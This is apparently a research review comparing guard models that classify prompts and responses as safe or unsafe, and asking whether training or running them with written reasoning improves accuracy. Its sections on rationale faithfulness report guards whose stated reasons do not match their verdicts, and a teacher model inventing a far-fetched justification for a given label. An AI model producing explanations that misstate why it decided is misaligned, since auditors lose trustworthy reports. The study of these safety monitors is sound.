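GuardReasoner scores 20.8 points higher on average than Llama Guard 3 and 5.5 points higher than GPT-4o prompted to reason. (The paper's abstract gives the second gap as 5.74 points, but the averages differ by 5.47.) GuardReasoner and Llama Guard 3 are both built on Llama 3.1 8B but were trained on different data. The gap between them is widest on detecting refusals, for which Llama Guard models have no label. On the other two tasks, GuardReasoner's lead over Llama Guard 3 averages 14.4 points.

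The comparison with GPT-4o has a different flaw. OpenAI's service rejected about 37% of the requests to GPT-4o, apparently because they contained harmful text, and Liu and colleagues counted every rejection as a verdict of "harmful" or "refusal". GPT-4o's score therefore partly reflects the service's filtering. Prompting GPT-4o to reason raised its average by 4.9 points, which is more direct evidence for reasoning because the model stayed the same. Prompting the older GPT-4 to reason raised its average by only 0.3 points.

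The most informative comparison is with WildGuard, a label-only guard from the Allen Institute for AI whose training set supplied most of GuardReasoner's data. GuardReasoner scores 2.1 points higher than WildGuard. But WildGuard has a different base model and wasn't trained on GuardReasoner's other three datasets, so even this gap doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

GuardReasoner's lead over WildGuard does not hold on benchmarks unrelated to its training data, as it should if reasoning helped a guard recognise unfamiliar harms. Seven of the 13 benchmarks come from collections outside the four training sets. GuardReasoner wins on only one of these, SafeRLHF (70.0% against 64.2%), which comes from the same group as BeaverTails, one of the training sets. The two guards tie on another, and WildGuard leads on the remaining five. Four of those leads are about a point or less, but on HarmBench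 prompts WildGuard scores 98.9% and GuardReasoner 91.9%. GuardReasoner's largest lead is on ToxicChat (78.8% against 70.8%), and it also leads on BeaverTails (87.6% against 84.4%), but it had trained on items from both.

The OpenAI Moderation set, whose labels follow OpenAI's own list of harms, is another test of the claim. Llama Guard 3 scores 79.7% on it and GuardReasoner 72.0%. With corrected labels, GuardReasoner leads 83.4% to 77.7%, but the annotators rechecked only the items that GuardReasoner got wrong. Liu and colleagues also present a case in which GuardReasoner describes a harm without a fixed category, but one case doesn't show that doing so makes its verdicts more accurate.

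The evidence on disguised intent is similar. On WildGuardTest prompts, some of which are adversarial, GuardReasoner scores 89.2%, compared with 76.2% for Llama Guard 3 and 88.9% for WildGuard. Because WildGuard scores nearly as high without writing any reasoning, most of GuardReasoner's advantage over Llama Guard 3 seems to come from training on adversarial examples.

### What each training stage contributed

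Liu and colleagues also ran ablations, in which they trained versions of the guard without some of the stages. These are the average F1 scores, in percent, for the three model sizes:

| Training | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only, WildGuard data | 74.3 | 73.6 | 78.9 |
| Labels only, all four datasets | 74.7 | 72.7 | 67.5 |
| SFT on reasoning traces | 81.0 | 81.9 | 83.3 |
| SFT, then DPO on the model's own hard items | 81.5 | 82.2 | 83.6 |
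| SFT, then DPO with hard items from several models | 82.0 | 82.6 | 84.0 |

Nearly all the improvement comes from SFT on the traces, which adds 6.3 points at 1 billion parameters and 15.9 at 8 billion compared with training on the same four datasets without reasoning. DPO adds another 0.7 to 1.0 points, and roughly half of that depends on the hard items from the additional models.

The size of the first gain depends on a label-only control with odd results. Its score falls from 74.7% to 67.5% as the model grows from 1 to 8 billion parameters. At 8 billion, adding three datasets to the WildGuard data reduces F1 on refusals from 87.7% to 56.6%. More data and a larger model should not normally lower scores this much, so there may have been a fault in the control's training or in how the datasets' labels were combined. Na trained a label-only guard from the same 1-billion-parameter base model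 on GuardReasoner's corpus, and it reached 81.4%, nearly seven points above Liu and colleagues' control. That difference would remove most of the apparent benefit of reasoning at that size. Sreedhar and colleagues at NVIDIA ran a more careful comparison on matched data.

### ThinkGuard and the order of the output

ThinkGuard provides a better control. Wen and colleagues gave labelled conversations from BeaverTails to two models larger than Llama Guard 3, GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which wrote critiques explaining why each conversation was safe or unsafe. The researchers then trained one copy of Llama Guard 3 on the labels and critiques, and another on the labels alone. The table gives F1 in percent on four benchmarks.

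| Model | BeaverTails | ToxicChat | OpenAI Moderation | WildGuardMix | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 64.5 | 43.4 | 77.2 | 72.6 | 64.4 |
| Llama Guard 3, further trained on labels | 83.7 | 56.0 | 75.6 | 73.8 | 72.3 |
| ThinkGuard | 82.3 | 63.5 | 75.4 | 78.7 | 74.8 |

ThinkGuard improves on the original Llama Guard 3 by 10.4 points, of which 7.9 come from training on labels alone and 2.5 from adding critiques. Compared with the label-only version, ThinkGuard is slightly worse on BeaverTails, the source of the training data, but 7.5 points better on ToxicChat and 4.9 points better on WildGuardMix. This pattern fits the argument from generalisation, although ThinkGuard showed no gain on OpenAI Moderation.

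Yet ThinkGuard is a verdict-first guard: it gives the label in a first turn and the critique in a second. Its training loss has two parts:

loss = −log P(y | x) − log P(c | x, y)

Here x is the conversation, y is the label and c is the critique. The first part trains the model to predict the label without seeing a critique, and the second trains it to write the critique once the label is known.

ThinkGuard writes its critique after its verdict, so any benefit from the critique must come from training. Learning to write critiques changes the same weights that produce the verdict, and may direct them toward features that matter for harm. It might also keep the model from fitting the BeaverTails labels too closely, which would explain why ThinkGuard does slightly worse on that dataset and better on two others. These results support training guards on written reasons, but weaken the claim that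 a guard must write its reasons before its verdict.

Wen and colleagues tested the order directly on BeaverTails. The table shows the results, in percent, with 15,000 training items. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for the harm categories, so rare categories count as much as common ones.

| Training | Accuracy | F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 79.1 | 83.7 | 75.4 |
| Critique, then verdict | 78.1 | 81.7 | 69.3 |
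| Verdict, then critique | 81.2 | 82.3 | 76.4 |

The reason-first guard did worse than the verdict-first one on all three measures, and worse than the label-only guard too. With 9,000 items, it was slightly ahead on F1, at 71.0% against 69.9%, but behind on the other two. The test may favour verdict-first training, because Llama Guard 3 already gave its verdict first and the teachers wrote their critiques to explain a known label. Those critiques may be poor training data for a model that has to produce its reasoning before its verdict.

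### Reasoning that considers both verdicts

If the problem is that traces are written to defend a known label, better traces might strengthen the case for reasoning first. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) tests this with a guard called ARBITER. Without seeing the label, Llama 3.1 8B writes the strongest case that a prompt is safe, then separately the strongest case that it is unsafe, and finally a comparison of the two. The researchers then train the same model on these traces together with the correct verdict.

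Islam and colleagues also changed the loss. Ordinary SFT weights every token equally, so a long reasoning trace can contribute far more to the loss than a short verdict. They instead average the loss separately over the reasoning, the verdict and other parts of the output, then add the averages using chosen weights, so a short verdict keeps its influence however long the reasoning is.

They trained guards on three datasets in turn and tested each on all three. Averaging their F1 scores gives the following picture, in percent:

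| Reasoning and loss | Same dataset as training | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, ordinary loss | 84.4 | 75.3 |
| One line of reasoning, ordinary loss | 74.5 | 67.3 |
| Both sides, ordinary loss | 77.6 | 71.3 |
| One line of reasoning, reweighted loss | 86.4 | 75.1 |
| Both sides, reweighted loss (ARBITER) | 86.0 | 76.8 |

With the ordinary loss, guards that used a single line of reasoning did worse than guards without reasoning in all nine combinations of training and test data. The largest drop was on ToxicChat, where guards trained on that dataset fell from 81.3% to 52.6%. With the reweighted loss, ARBITER beat the guard without reasoning in eight of the nine combinations. Arguing both sides added 1.7 points over a single line of reasoning on unfamiliar datasets and nothing on familiar ones, which fits the idea that arguing both sides discourages shortcuts.

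But the study did not test the reweighted loss on the guard without reasoning. That guard's verdict was also only a small part of its output, because it had to produce formatting and a list of the words that made a prompt unsafe. The new loss might have helped it as well, so ARBITER's lead of about 1.5 points could come from the loss or the reasoning.

### Whether the written reason explains the verdict

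An auditor needs to know whether a guard's reason is accurate and whether it led to the verdict. Liu and colleagues tested neither directly. In their relabelling study, they measured only whether people agreed with GuardReasoner's predictions, and they call this agreement a crude proxy for explainability. A fluent explanation could help an annotator notice a wrong label, but it could also lead the annotator to accept a wrong prediction.

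An example output in *ThinkGuard* shows how a model can generate reasons to fit a label it has already given. A user asks how to ride the subway without paying, and the 70-billion-parameter teacher model puts the exchange in a category that covers violence, aiding and abetting, and incitement. The explanation that follows gives a far-fetched reason for counting fare evasion as violence: "Maybe because fare evasion can sometimes lead to confrontations".

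Even guards that reason first don't always follow their own reasoning. In *ConsisGuard*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) describe guards that identify a harm and then rule "safe", or that block a message after writing nothing to justify it. They had a model score each output from 1 to 10 for whether the reasoning applied the safety rules correctly and whether the verdict followed from it. Outputs with lower scores also had lower F1. They then trained guards on consistent traces and aligned the internal activations behind the reasoning with those behind the verdict. At 7 billion parameters, the activation step raised F1 on prompts slightly, from 81.1% to 81.6%. But making a guard more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. A version trained with DPO instead had a higher consistency score, 9.65 against 9.36, but a lower F1 of 80.7%.

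A consistent trace may still have had no effect on the verdict. Na tested this by sampling several traces for the same input, and found that a majority vote over them changed the verdict on only about 5% of inputs. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports 2.5% for text. Both papers conclude that the verdict is largely settled before the guard writes its trace. But resampling is a weak test, because different traces could lead to the same verdict by relying on the same decisive fact. A more revealing test would change that fact in the trace and check whether the verdict changes too. Na also found that the model's internal state already pointed to the eventual verdict early in the trace, which is stronger evidence for the papers' conclusion.

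*OmniGuard* (2025) calls its guard's critique an "intermediate representation" of the decision process, but lists it as the last output, after the safety judgment and the violated categories. *RealGuard* uses a separate component to write explanations for auditors. In one of its published failures, the guard labels a harmful response as harmless and the explanation states that the response contains no harmful content, so an auditor who read only the explanation would not notice the error.

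The explanation can also misstate the evidence. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate*, studied guards that judge images together with text. They split each written reason into separate claims about the picture and had a model check them. When a 7-billion-parameter model reasoned directly, the image supported between 73% and 81% of its claims, depending on the dataset. A 32-billion-parameter model did slightly worse on all four datasets. A more elaborate method raised the larger model's accuracy on a set of memes from 60.5% to 72.6%, but the share of supported claims fell from 69.1% to 59.1%. Some reasons described the image correctly and reached the right verdict but named the wrong harm. A text guard can also name the wrong harm, and a score based only on verdicts would not reveal the mistake.

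A written reason still has some use in an audit. Without knowing how the guard reached its verdict, a reviewer can check whether the message contains what the reason attributes to it and whether the operator's rules forbid it. Na accepts this benefit but proposes a label-only guard that generates an explanation only when someone asks for one. For each unsafe verdict, ARBITER lists the words in the prompt that it relied on, which is narrower than a written reason and easier to test. Islam and colleagues ran such a test and report that the verdicts did depend on those words.

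## The case for using reasoning only in training

A safety label only marks a message as "safe" or "unsafe", while a reasoning trace can also identify the harm, the words that point to it and the facts that decide the verdict. A model that learns to predict such traces has to learn which features of a message matter, and it could then use those features to give a verdict without writing out its reasoning. On this view, developers should train the model on reasoning but not have it generate reasoning for every message it classifies.

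This position holds only if training on reasoning traces makes a classifier more accurate than training on labels alone, and if that gain remains when the classifier stops writing its reasoning.

### A separate task for the reasoning

Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, introduced an early version of the method for general language tasks. They prompted PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, to write a short piece of reasoning for each training item. They then trained T5 models, which had between 220 million and 11 billion parameters, on two tasks. If the input began with a "label" prefix, the student had to give the label, and if it began with a "rationale" prefix, the student had to write the reasoning. The loss adds the two:

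loss = −log p(y | x, label prefix) − λ log p(r | x, rationale prefix)

Here x is the input, y the label and r the reasoning, and λ sets how much the reasoning counts. In some other designs, the student receives r as an extra input, so a large model has to write the reasoning before the student can answer. With separate tasks, the student learns to answer from x alone, and the operator never has to ask for the reasoning. Training on the reasoning can still affect the label because both tasks adjust the same weights.

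The table gives accuracy in percent for the 220-million-parameter student. The task in e-SNLI and ANLI is to judge whether one text follows from another, and SVAMP contains arithmetic word problems.

| Training | e-SNLI | ANLI | CommonsenseQA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 88.4 | 43.6 | 62.2 | 62.6 |
| Reasoning and label in one output | 88.9 | 43.5 | 61.4 | 63.0 |
| Reasoning and label as separate tasks | 89.5 | 49.6 | 63.3 | 65.5 |

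Students trained to produce the reasoning and the label as separate tasks beat students trained on labels alone on all four datasets, though by only about a point on e-SNLI and CommonsenseQA. Putting the reasoning and the label in one output made little difference and sometimes hurt performance. With separate tasks, a student trained on an eighth of the e-SNLI items beat a label-only student trained on all of them. On the other three datasets, it needed between 25% and 80% of the items to do so.

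Traces from a weaker teacher with 20 billion parameters added only 0.4 points on SVAMP, compared with 2.9 for traces from PaLM. This suggests that the content of the traces matters, but Hsieh and colleagues did not test which part.

### Reasoning placed after the answer

Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) analyzed the traces to find out in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*. Their teacher was a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, and their students were GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B, none much larger than 2 billion parameters. The students learned to answer multiple-choice questions from three datasets of everyday and elementary-science knowledge. One question is whether a nerd or a bodybuilder would be likely to pitch a baseball faster. The reasoning in the teacher's trace is that bodybuilders are typically stronger, which could make their throws faster.

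The researchers varied where the trace stood and what it contained. These are the averages for the three students, in percent:

| Training target | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | QuaRel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 66.5 | 58.4 | 69.8 |
| Trace, then label | 69.5 | 66.4 | 73.7 |
| Label, then trace | 72.0 | 70.6 | 76.9 |
| Shuffled trace, then label | 26.6 | 38.5 | 32.9 |
| Label, then shuffled trace | 71.0 | 69.0 | 76.0 |
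| Label, then 15 key words from the trace | 73.3 | 71.5 | 77.7 |
| Label, then 15 words similar to the label | 67.0 | 58.4 | 69.2 |

Student models did better when trained with the reasoning trace after the label rather than before it, in all nine combinations of student and dataset. In use, a student trained this way can stop after giving the label, so it benefits from the reasoning without writing any.

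Shuffling the words of each trace hardly mattered when the trace came after the label, but when the trace came first, the students got only a third of QuaRel questions right. Guessing would get about half right, since each question has two options, so these students must often have failed to produce a usable answer. Similarly, when Wadhwa and colleagues replaced most of the words with a mask symbol, the students wrote mask symbols until they reached the length limit. These failures are weak evidence that coherent reasoning helps a student find the answer, because a student that has learned to write nonsense first may never reach an answer.

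The researchers chose the key words by estimating how much each word in a trace affected a model's answer. They kept the 15 highest-scoring tokens from traces that averaged 36. For the baseball question, these included "strength", "throw" and "faster". Words that human annotators picked as important helped less, giving 73.4% on QuaRel. Words that tend to occur in similar contexts to the label gave no benefit, so the useful words have to connect the question with its answer.

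In Wei and colleagues' prompting experiments, reasoning after the answer didn't help, but there the weights stayed fixed. In training, they change as the student learns to maximise

log p(y | x) + log p(r | x, y)

and both terms depend on the model's internal representation of the question. If training adjusts that representation so that it predicts "strength" and "throw", it may also become better for choosing the bodybuilder. Word order would then matter little, because the representation has to contain the right concepts and not an argument.

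Measurements inside GPT-2 fit this account. Wadhwa and colleagues estimated which answer the model favoured at each layer, using questions that all the versions answered correctly. In 80% of cases, students trained with the trace after the label gave the right answer a probability above 0.6 by layer 32. Students trained on labels alone did not reach that level until layer 44. The researchers also put meaningless tokens before the label to test whether extra computation could explain the gains. About 11 of these tokens improved GPT-2's accuracy, but no number of them improved it as much as real traces did. Wadhwa and colleagues say they have ruled out some explanations but have not fully established the mechanism.

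A small model can often answer these questions in a single pass. A long calculation would be different because the model needs its earlier results to continue. Moderation may be more like the baseball question when one fact about a message decides the verdict. The test of output order in *ThinkGuard* supports this view. On BeaverTails, a guard that gave its verdict before its critique was more accurate than one that wrote the critique first.

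### Whether the traces have to be correct

If a trace helps by directing a student toward relevant concepts, a false trace should do harm. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, tested this on questions about a given passage. They used rules to build a two-step trace for each question, which stated the type of question and then the fact in the passage that answers it. For the false version, they chose a wrong type and a wrong fact but kept the right answer. The trace came before the answer in both versions. The table gives the accuracy of the final answers, in percent:

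| Dataset | Student | Answers only | Correct traces | False traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO QA | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO QA | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI QA | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI QA | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

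No kind of training consistently performs best. One CoTemp question asks where a man worked while he was also employed by Haigazian University in 1965 and 1966. A student model trained on false traces generated a trace that identified his work for a Royal Air Force college in 1959 as the fact needed, but it still correctly answered "History Museum of Armenia". It must have found the answer in the passage without using the trace.

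Bhambri and colleagues conclude that a correct trace does not reliably lead to a correct answer. The results for the small students support this, although Qwen's 3.4% on MARCO seems to reflect a failure to give answers in the expected form. The result for the 8-billion-parameter student is less clear, since it scored 3.6 points lower with false traces than with answers only, and 0.9 points lower with correct traces. Correctness may matter more for larger students, but one dataset is not enough to establish that.

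These results support the case in part, since they suggest that a student can often do without its written reasoning. They also weaken it, because training on correct traces was worse than training on no traces for two of the three datasets. Those traces were short and formulaic, and free-form traces may contain more that is worth learning. When Bhambri and colleagues trained four students on CoTemp with traces from DeepSeek-R1 and three alternatives, R1's traces gave the highest accuracy for three of the four students.

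However, people found the R1 traces the hardest to follow. A separate group of 25 participants rated each kind of trace for interpretability, and R1's scored about 3.4 out of 5, while the rule-based traces scored above 4.5. The text that trains a model best may therefore be a poor explanation for a user or an auditor, which is one reason to produce training text and explanations separately.

### A reasoning head that is switched off

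By *RealGuard*'s measurements, ThinkGuard takes 38 milliseconds to give its verdict and another 1,453 to write its critique, which the operator can skip. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) also describes a guard that classifies first and explains afterwards.

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation*, separated the two functions more completely by attaching two output components, or heads, to one transformer. The classification head reads the internal state at the last token of the input and gives a score for each possible label. The reasoning head predicts text. During training, the teacher's reasoning and the correct label follow the input, and the reasoning head learns to predict every next token of the whole sequence. The transformer reads from left to right, so the classification head never has access to the reasoning. The combined loss is

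loss = β × classification loss + α × next-token loss

In use, the operator switches off the reasoning head, and the model classifies each input in one pass without generating text. Llama 3.1 8B handled 415 queries per second this way, compared with 4 when it wrote out its reasoning.

The teacher, Gemini 2.5 Flash, saw the correct label and wrote two to five sentences to justify it without stating it. Xu and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks from SuperGLUE, a benchmark of language understanding, and ran controls with altered training text. These are average scores, in percent:

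| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Classification head only | 86.3 | 77.3 |
| Both heads, labels but no reasoning | 86.0 | 78.4 |
| Both heads, matching reasoning | 87.5 | 81.6 |
| Both heads, mismatched reasoning | 82.5 | 65.1 |

Mismatched reasoning hurt performance considerably in Xu and colleagues' experiments, whereas shuffled reasoning did almost no harm in Wadhwa and colleagues' experiments. Wadhwa and colleagues scrambled the words within each trace, so each question kept its relevant concepts. Xu and colleagues broke the link between a trace and its input, which pointed the model toward the wrong concepts. These results suggest that a trace helps through its content and needs little logical order.

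The average gains over labels alone are less secure than they appear. About 0.9 of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's 1.2-point gain came from a single task with 250 test items. The smaller model's accuracy on COPA, a test of cause and effect, rose from 72.2% to 89.2%, but the control without reasoning reached 91.4%. A fourth model, Qwen3-4B, gained half a point when the reasoning had half the weight of the labels but lost nearly a point when the two had equal weight. Each result comes from one training run, and none of the tasks concerns safety.

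### Training on reasoning about intent

In *DT-Guard*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to moderation. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, on about 812,000 prompts and responses. A larger model, GLM-5.1, wrote reasoning for each item, then labelled its intent (normal, risky or attack), its category of harm (one of nine) and its safety (safe, unsafe or borderline), in that order. The intermediate labels are meant to teach the guard to distinguish requests that share a dangerous subject but differ in intent. In use, DT-Guard outputs only the three labels, without the reasoning.

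When GLM-5.1's judgment conflicted with an item's original label, it judged the item three more times. If those judgments disagreed, the item was labeled borderline. Reasoning seems most likely to help on these borderline items, and identifying them let the researchers compare several ways of allocating reasoning traces. All the guards in the table learned the intent labels and answered without reasoning. The scores are average F1, in percent, on ten prompt benchmarks and seven response benchmarks.

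| Items with reasoning traces | Prompts | Responses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 84.8 | 85.6 |
| All | 83.1 | 82.4 | 82.8 |
| Half, chosen without regard to difficulty | 84.0 | 83.9 | 84.0 |
| All borderline items and half of the rest | 85.9 | 86.0 | 86.0 |

Training the guard on traces for every item lowered its score by 2.8 points. Liu, Miao and colleagues attribute this to a format mismatch, because the guard had learned to write its reasoning first and then had to answer without it. Hsieh's prefixes and Xu's two heads avoid this by training the model to answer directly on every item.

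Selective traces raised the average by 0.4 points, with a loss on prompts and a gain on responses. Scores on individual benchmarks changed much more. F1 rose from 87.4% to 93.6% on XSTest's prompts and fell from 79.8% to 70.2% on Sorry-Bench, another set of prompts. Given changes that large, a 0.4-point gain is too small to show that the traces helped.

Two more training stages raised the guard's average to 87.8%. The researchers sampled three outputs for each training item. They used the items that the guard got wrong all three times for further SFT with reasoning, which raised the average to 86.4%. Items with both right and wrong outputs supplied pairs for DPO, the training on preferred and rejected outputs that GuardReasoner also uses. DPO added the remaining 1.4 points. Those pairs included reasoning, so traces may have contributed more here than in the first stage. But the researchers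 didn't train the label-only guard in equivalent stages, and training on hard cases might have improved it just as much.

### Latent reasoning in CoLaGuard

The methods described so far give up the extra serial computation that a written chain provides, but latent reasoning keeps some of it. After reading the message, the model makes several more passes, and each one takes the previous pass's internal state as input in place of a written token.

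Sai, Wen and Chen (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, built a guard of this kind, CoLaGuard, from Llama 3.1 8B and GuardReasoner's training traces. Earlier work had found that removing too much of the reasoning at once makes training unstable, so they replaced the written steps one at a time. Let x be the instructions and the exchange to be judged, r₁ to rₘ the written steps of a trace, and y the safety labels. In stage 0, the model learns to write all the reasoning and then the labels:

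loss₀ = −log p(r₁, …, rₘ, y | x)

In stage k, latent states z replace the first k steps, up to a maximum of six:

lossₖ = −log p(rₖ₊₁, …, rₘ, y | x, z₁, …, z_ℓ), where ℓ = min(k, 6)

About 80% of the traces have six steps or fewer. A last stage removes whatever text remains in the longer ones:

final loss = −log p(y | x, z₁, …, z₆)

For a trace with eight steps, the material between the message and the labels changes as follows:

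| Stage | Before the labels |
|---|---|
| 0 | r₁ to r₈ |
| 1 | z₁, then r₂ to r₈ |
| 2 | z₁ and z₂, then r₃ to r₈ |
| 6 | z₁ to z₆, then r₇ and r₈ |
| Final | z₁ to z₆ |

The latent states have no target text of their own. Training adjusts them only so that they help predict the steps and labels that follow.

One difficulty is that a language model normally takes in token embeddings, the vectors that stand for words, and its internal states look different from these. CoLaGuard therefore mixes the last internal state h with an average of the embeddings e(v) of likely next tokens v, weighted by their probabilities:

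next input = α h + (1 − α) Σ p(v | h) e(v)

Training starts at α = 1, which is plain feedback of the internal state, and lowers α to 0.6. A small extra network then adapts the mixture. The guard's average F1 on prompts and responses was 81.8% with plain feedback throughout and 83.8% with the mixture.

CoLaGuard roughly matched the 8-billion-parameter GuardReasoner. Its average F1 was 84.23% on prompts, compared with GuardReasoner's 84.40%, and 83.33% on responses, compared with 83.13%. These averages weight all benchmarks equally. When benchmarks are weighted by size, as in the GuardReasoner paper, CoLaGuard is about a point behind on prompts, mainly because of ToxicChat, and slightly ahead on responses.

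In Sai and colleagues' test, CoLaGuard took 342 milliseconds per query and GuardReasoner took 4,408, so CoLaGuard was 12.9 times as fast. That ratio applies only to this set-up, since GuardReasoner took 36 milliseconds in Liu, Gao and colleagues' own test. CoLaGuard still took about three times as long as Llama Guard 3, a classifier of the same size that gives its label directly and took 111 milliseconds in Sai and colleagues' test.

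*RealGuard* replaces the reasoning with latent steps one task at a time, starting with whether the prompt is harmful, and lets the guard stop those steps early. The 8-billion-parameter version averages 1.6 latent passes, whereas GuardReasoner writes 269 tokens of reasoning. RealGuard still has a slightly higher mean F1, at 84.9% against 84.0%. *LPG* (2026) describes a latent guard that works with rules the operator supplies.

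### Recovering the reasoning on request

A latent guard produces no written reasoning for an auditor to read. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, by the researchers behind ARBITER, addresses this with LR-Guard. LR-Guard replaces ARBITER's two opposing cases and its comparison of them with 32 extra input positions, or slots: eight for each case and 16 for the comparison.

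Training brings each group of slots close to the teacher's internal states for the same stage. If hᵢ summarises ARBITER's states while it writes stage i, and zᵢ summarises the student's slots for that stage, this part of the loss is

alignment loss = Σ [1 − cos(hᵢ, zᵢ)]

where cos is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Other terms train the verdict on the correct label, copy ARBITER's probabilities for each label, and train a second component to rebuild ARBITER's text from the slots. When ARBITER's verdict is wrong, the student ignores its comparison and label probabilities and gives less weight to its two cases.

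LR-Guard beat ARBITER, which writes long arguments, in six of nine combinations of training and test data. On datasets the guards had not been trained on, their average scores differed by less than a tenth of a point. Unlike CoLaGuard, LR-Guard processes all its slots in a single pass, so the slots allow more computation within each layer but add no sequential steps. ARBITER's accuracy on these benchmarks therefore does not seem to depend on the serial computation that writing makes possible.

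Handling one prompt at a time, LR-Guard took 505 milliseconds per prompt and ARBITER took 9,821, which made LR-Guard 19.4 times as fast. With batches of 50, it was 10.9 times as fast. Rebuilding the reasoning as well raised LR-Guard's time for a single prompt to 2,800 milliseconds, but an operator would need to do this only for the verdicts under audit.

One annotator compared 100 rebuilt traces with ARBITER's originals. The case for "safe" kept its meaning in 89% of them, the case for "unsafe" in 95% and the comparison in 84%, but all three parts kept their meaning in only 72%. In 15% of the traces, the conclusion of the rebuilt comparison differed from LR-Guard's verdict, so an auditor would sometimes read an argument against the decision under review. Even an accurate reconstruction shows the reasoning ARBITER would have produced, which may not be how LR-Guard reached its verdict.

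The researchers also tested whether the slots affect the verdict by replacing the slots' internal states with those from another prompt that LR-Guard had classified correctly. States from a prompt with the same label raised the model's confidence in the right verdict on average, and states from a prompt with the opposite label generally lowered it. This is stronger evidence than resampling written traces provides, because the test changes the reasoning and measures the effect. But slots that only stored a provisional verdict would produce the same result, so the test doesn't establish that they contain two cases and a comparison.

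### Whether the traces made the difference

When CoLaGuard matches GuardReasoner, it shows that a guard can reach that accuracy without writing out its reasoning. The reasoning traces may not have helped, though, because both guards learned from the same traces and labels, and a guard trained on the labels alone might have scored as high. Testing whether the traces helped requires a label-only control with the same base model and data. The table covers guards that learn from reasoning but can answer without writing it first.

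| Guard | Label-only control | Effect of traces on average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ThinkGuard | Yes | +2.5 points |
| DT-Guard | Yes | −2.8 with all traces, +0.4 with selected ones |
| CoLaGuard | No | Unknown |
| RealGuard | No | Unknown |
| LR-Guard | No | Unknown |

Sai and colleagues use Llama Guard 3 as their main example of a guard without reasoning. CoLaGuard beats it by 8.2 points, but the two were trained on different data. WildGuard is a closer comparison, because most of CoLaGuard's training data came from it. WildGuard scores 84.0% on prompts, compared with CoLaGuard's 84.2%, and 81.0% on responses, 2.3 points below CoLaGuard. As in the comparison with GuardReasoner, differences in base model and data could explain the gap on responses.

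Sai and colleagues also ran CoLaGuard with fewer latent steps than it was trained with. Its average F1 fell from 83.8% with six steps to 80.9% with none. The lower score is still 5.4 points above Llama Guard 3's, which they take as evidence that training on reasoning helps even without latent steps, but that comparison has the same problem with training data. The 2.9-point drop shows that this guard uses its latent steps, but not that a guard needs them, because one trained from the start to answer immediately would have learned to do without them.

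RealGuard's lead over GuardReasoner is also hard to interpret because RealGuard starts from the finished GuardReasoner models and trains them further. Qwen3Guard, which answers directly, comes within half a point of RealGuard with half as many parameters and at about the same speed, though it was trained on different data.

The LR-Guard researchers list several label-only guards trained on the same datasets as LR-Guard. WildGuard ties the LR-Guard version trained on WildGuard's data when both are tested on that data (88.9%), and trails it by 0.4 points on AEGIS 2.0, another set of labelled prompts. The best label-only guards for the other two training sets trail LR-Guard by 0.5 and 1.5 points on test data from the same source as their training data. These guards have different base models, and LR-Guard also inherits the reweighted loss, which Islam and colleagues never tried on a guard without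 reasoning.

*GuardReasoner-VL* (2025) describes a guard for images and text and includes a control without reasoning. The version trained on reasoning traces outperforms the control, but it also writes out its reasoning in use, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of training on reasoning from the benefit of writing it out. Sreedhar and colleagues can separate the two because their guards can answer with or without written reasoning after the same training.

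A fair control for CoLaGuard would train Llama 3.1 8B on the labels in GuardReasoner's dataset for as long as CoLaGuard trained. CoLaGuard made about ten passes through the data, three to learn the written reasoning and one for each of the seven later stages. Na ran the nearest equivalent for GuardReasoner's training recipe, at 1 and 3 billion parameters, keeping the base model and removing only the reasoning.

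## The case that classification gains little from reasoning

If a guard trained on labels alone is as accurate as one trained on reasoning traces, a developer doesn't need to collect the traces. Researchers who expect this result think of moderation as recognition. In the problem about the cafeteria's apples, a model has to work out 23 − 20 before it can add 6. It needs no such intermediate result to classify a request for a way to make a neighbour's dog ill without anyone finding out. The request is harmful because of what it means, and a network that represents its meaning well can label it in a single pass. On this view, written reasoning helps when a model must compute an answer in steps, and most moderation decisions don't require that.

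Much of the evidence comes from outside moderation, so its force depends on how closely the tasks resemble a guard's.

### Where prompting for reasoning helps

Sprague and colleagues searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompting with direct answers, in 1,218 experiments. Reasoning added an average of 14.2 points in symbolic tasks such as tracking objects or sorting words, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. In all other categories together, the average score was 56.8 with reasoning and 56.1 without. Even that small gain overstates the benefit of reasoning, because reasoning uses more computation. A fair test would give both methods the same amount of computation, for instance by combining the direct answers to several differently worded prompts.

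The researchers then ran 14 models on 20 datasets. Chain-of-thought improved scores by as much as 66.9 points on GSM8K, but brought little or no gain on questions about common sense, language understanding or reading comprehension. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, as much as 95% of the improvement came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's output.

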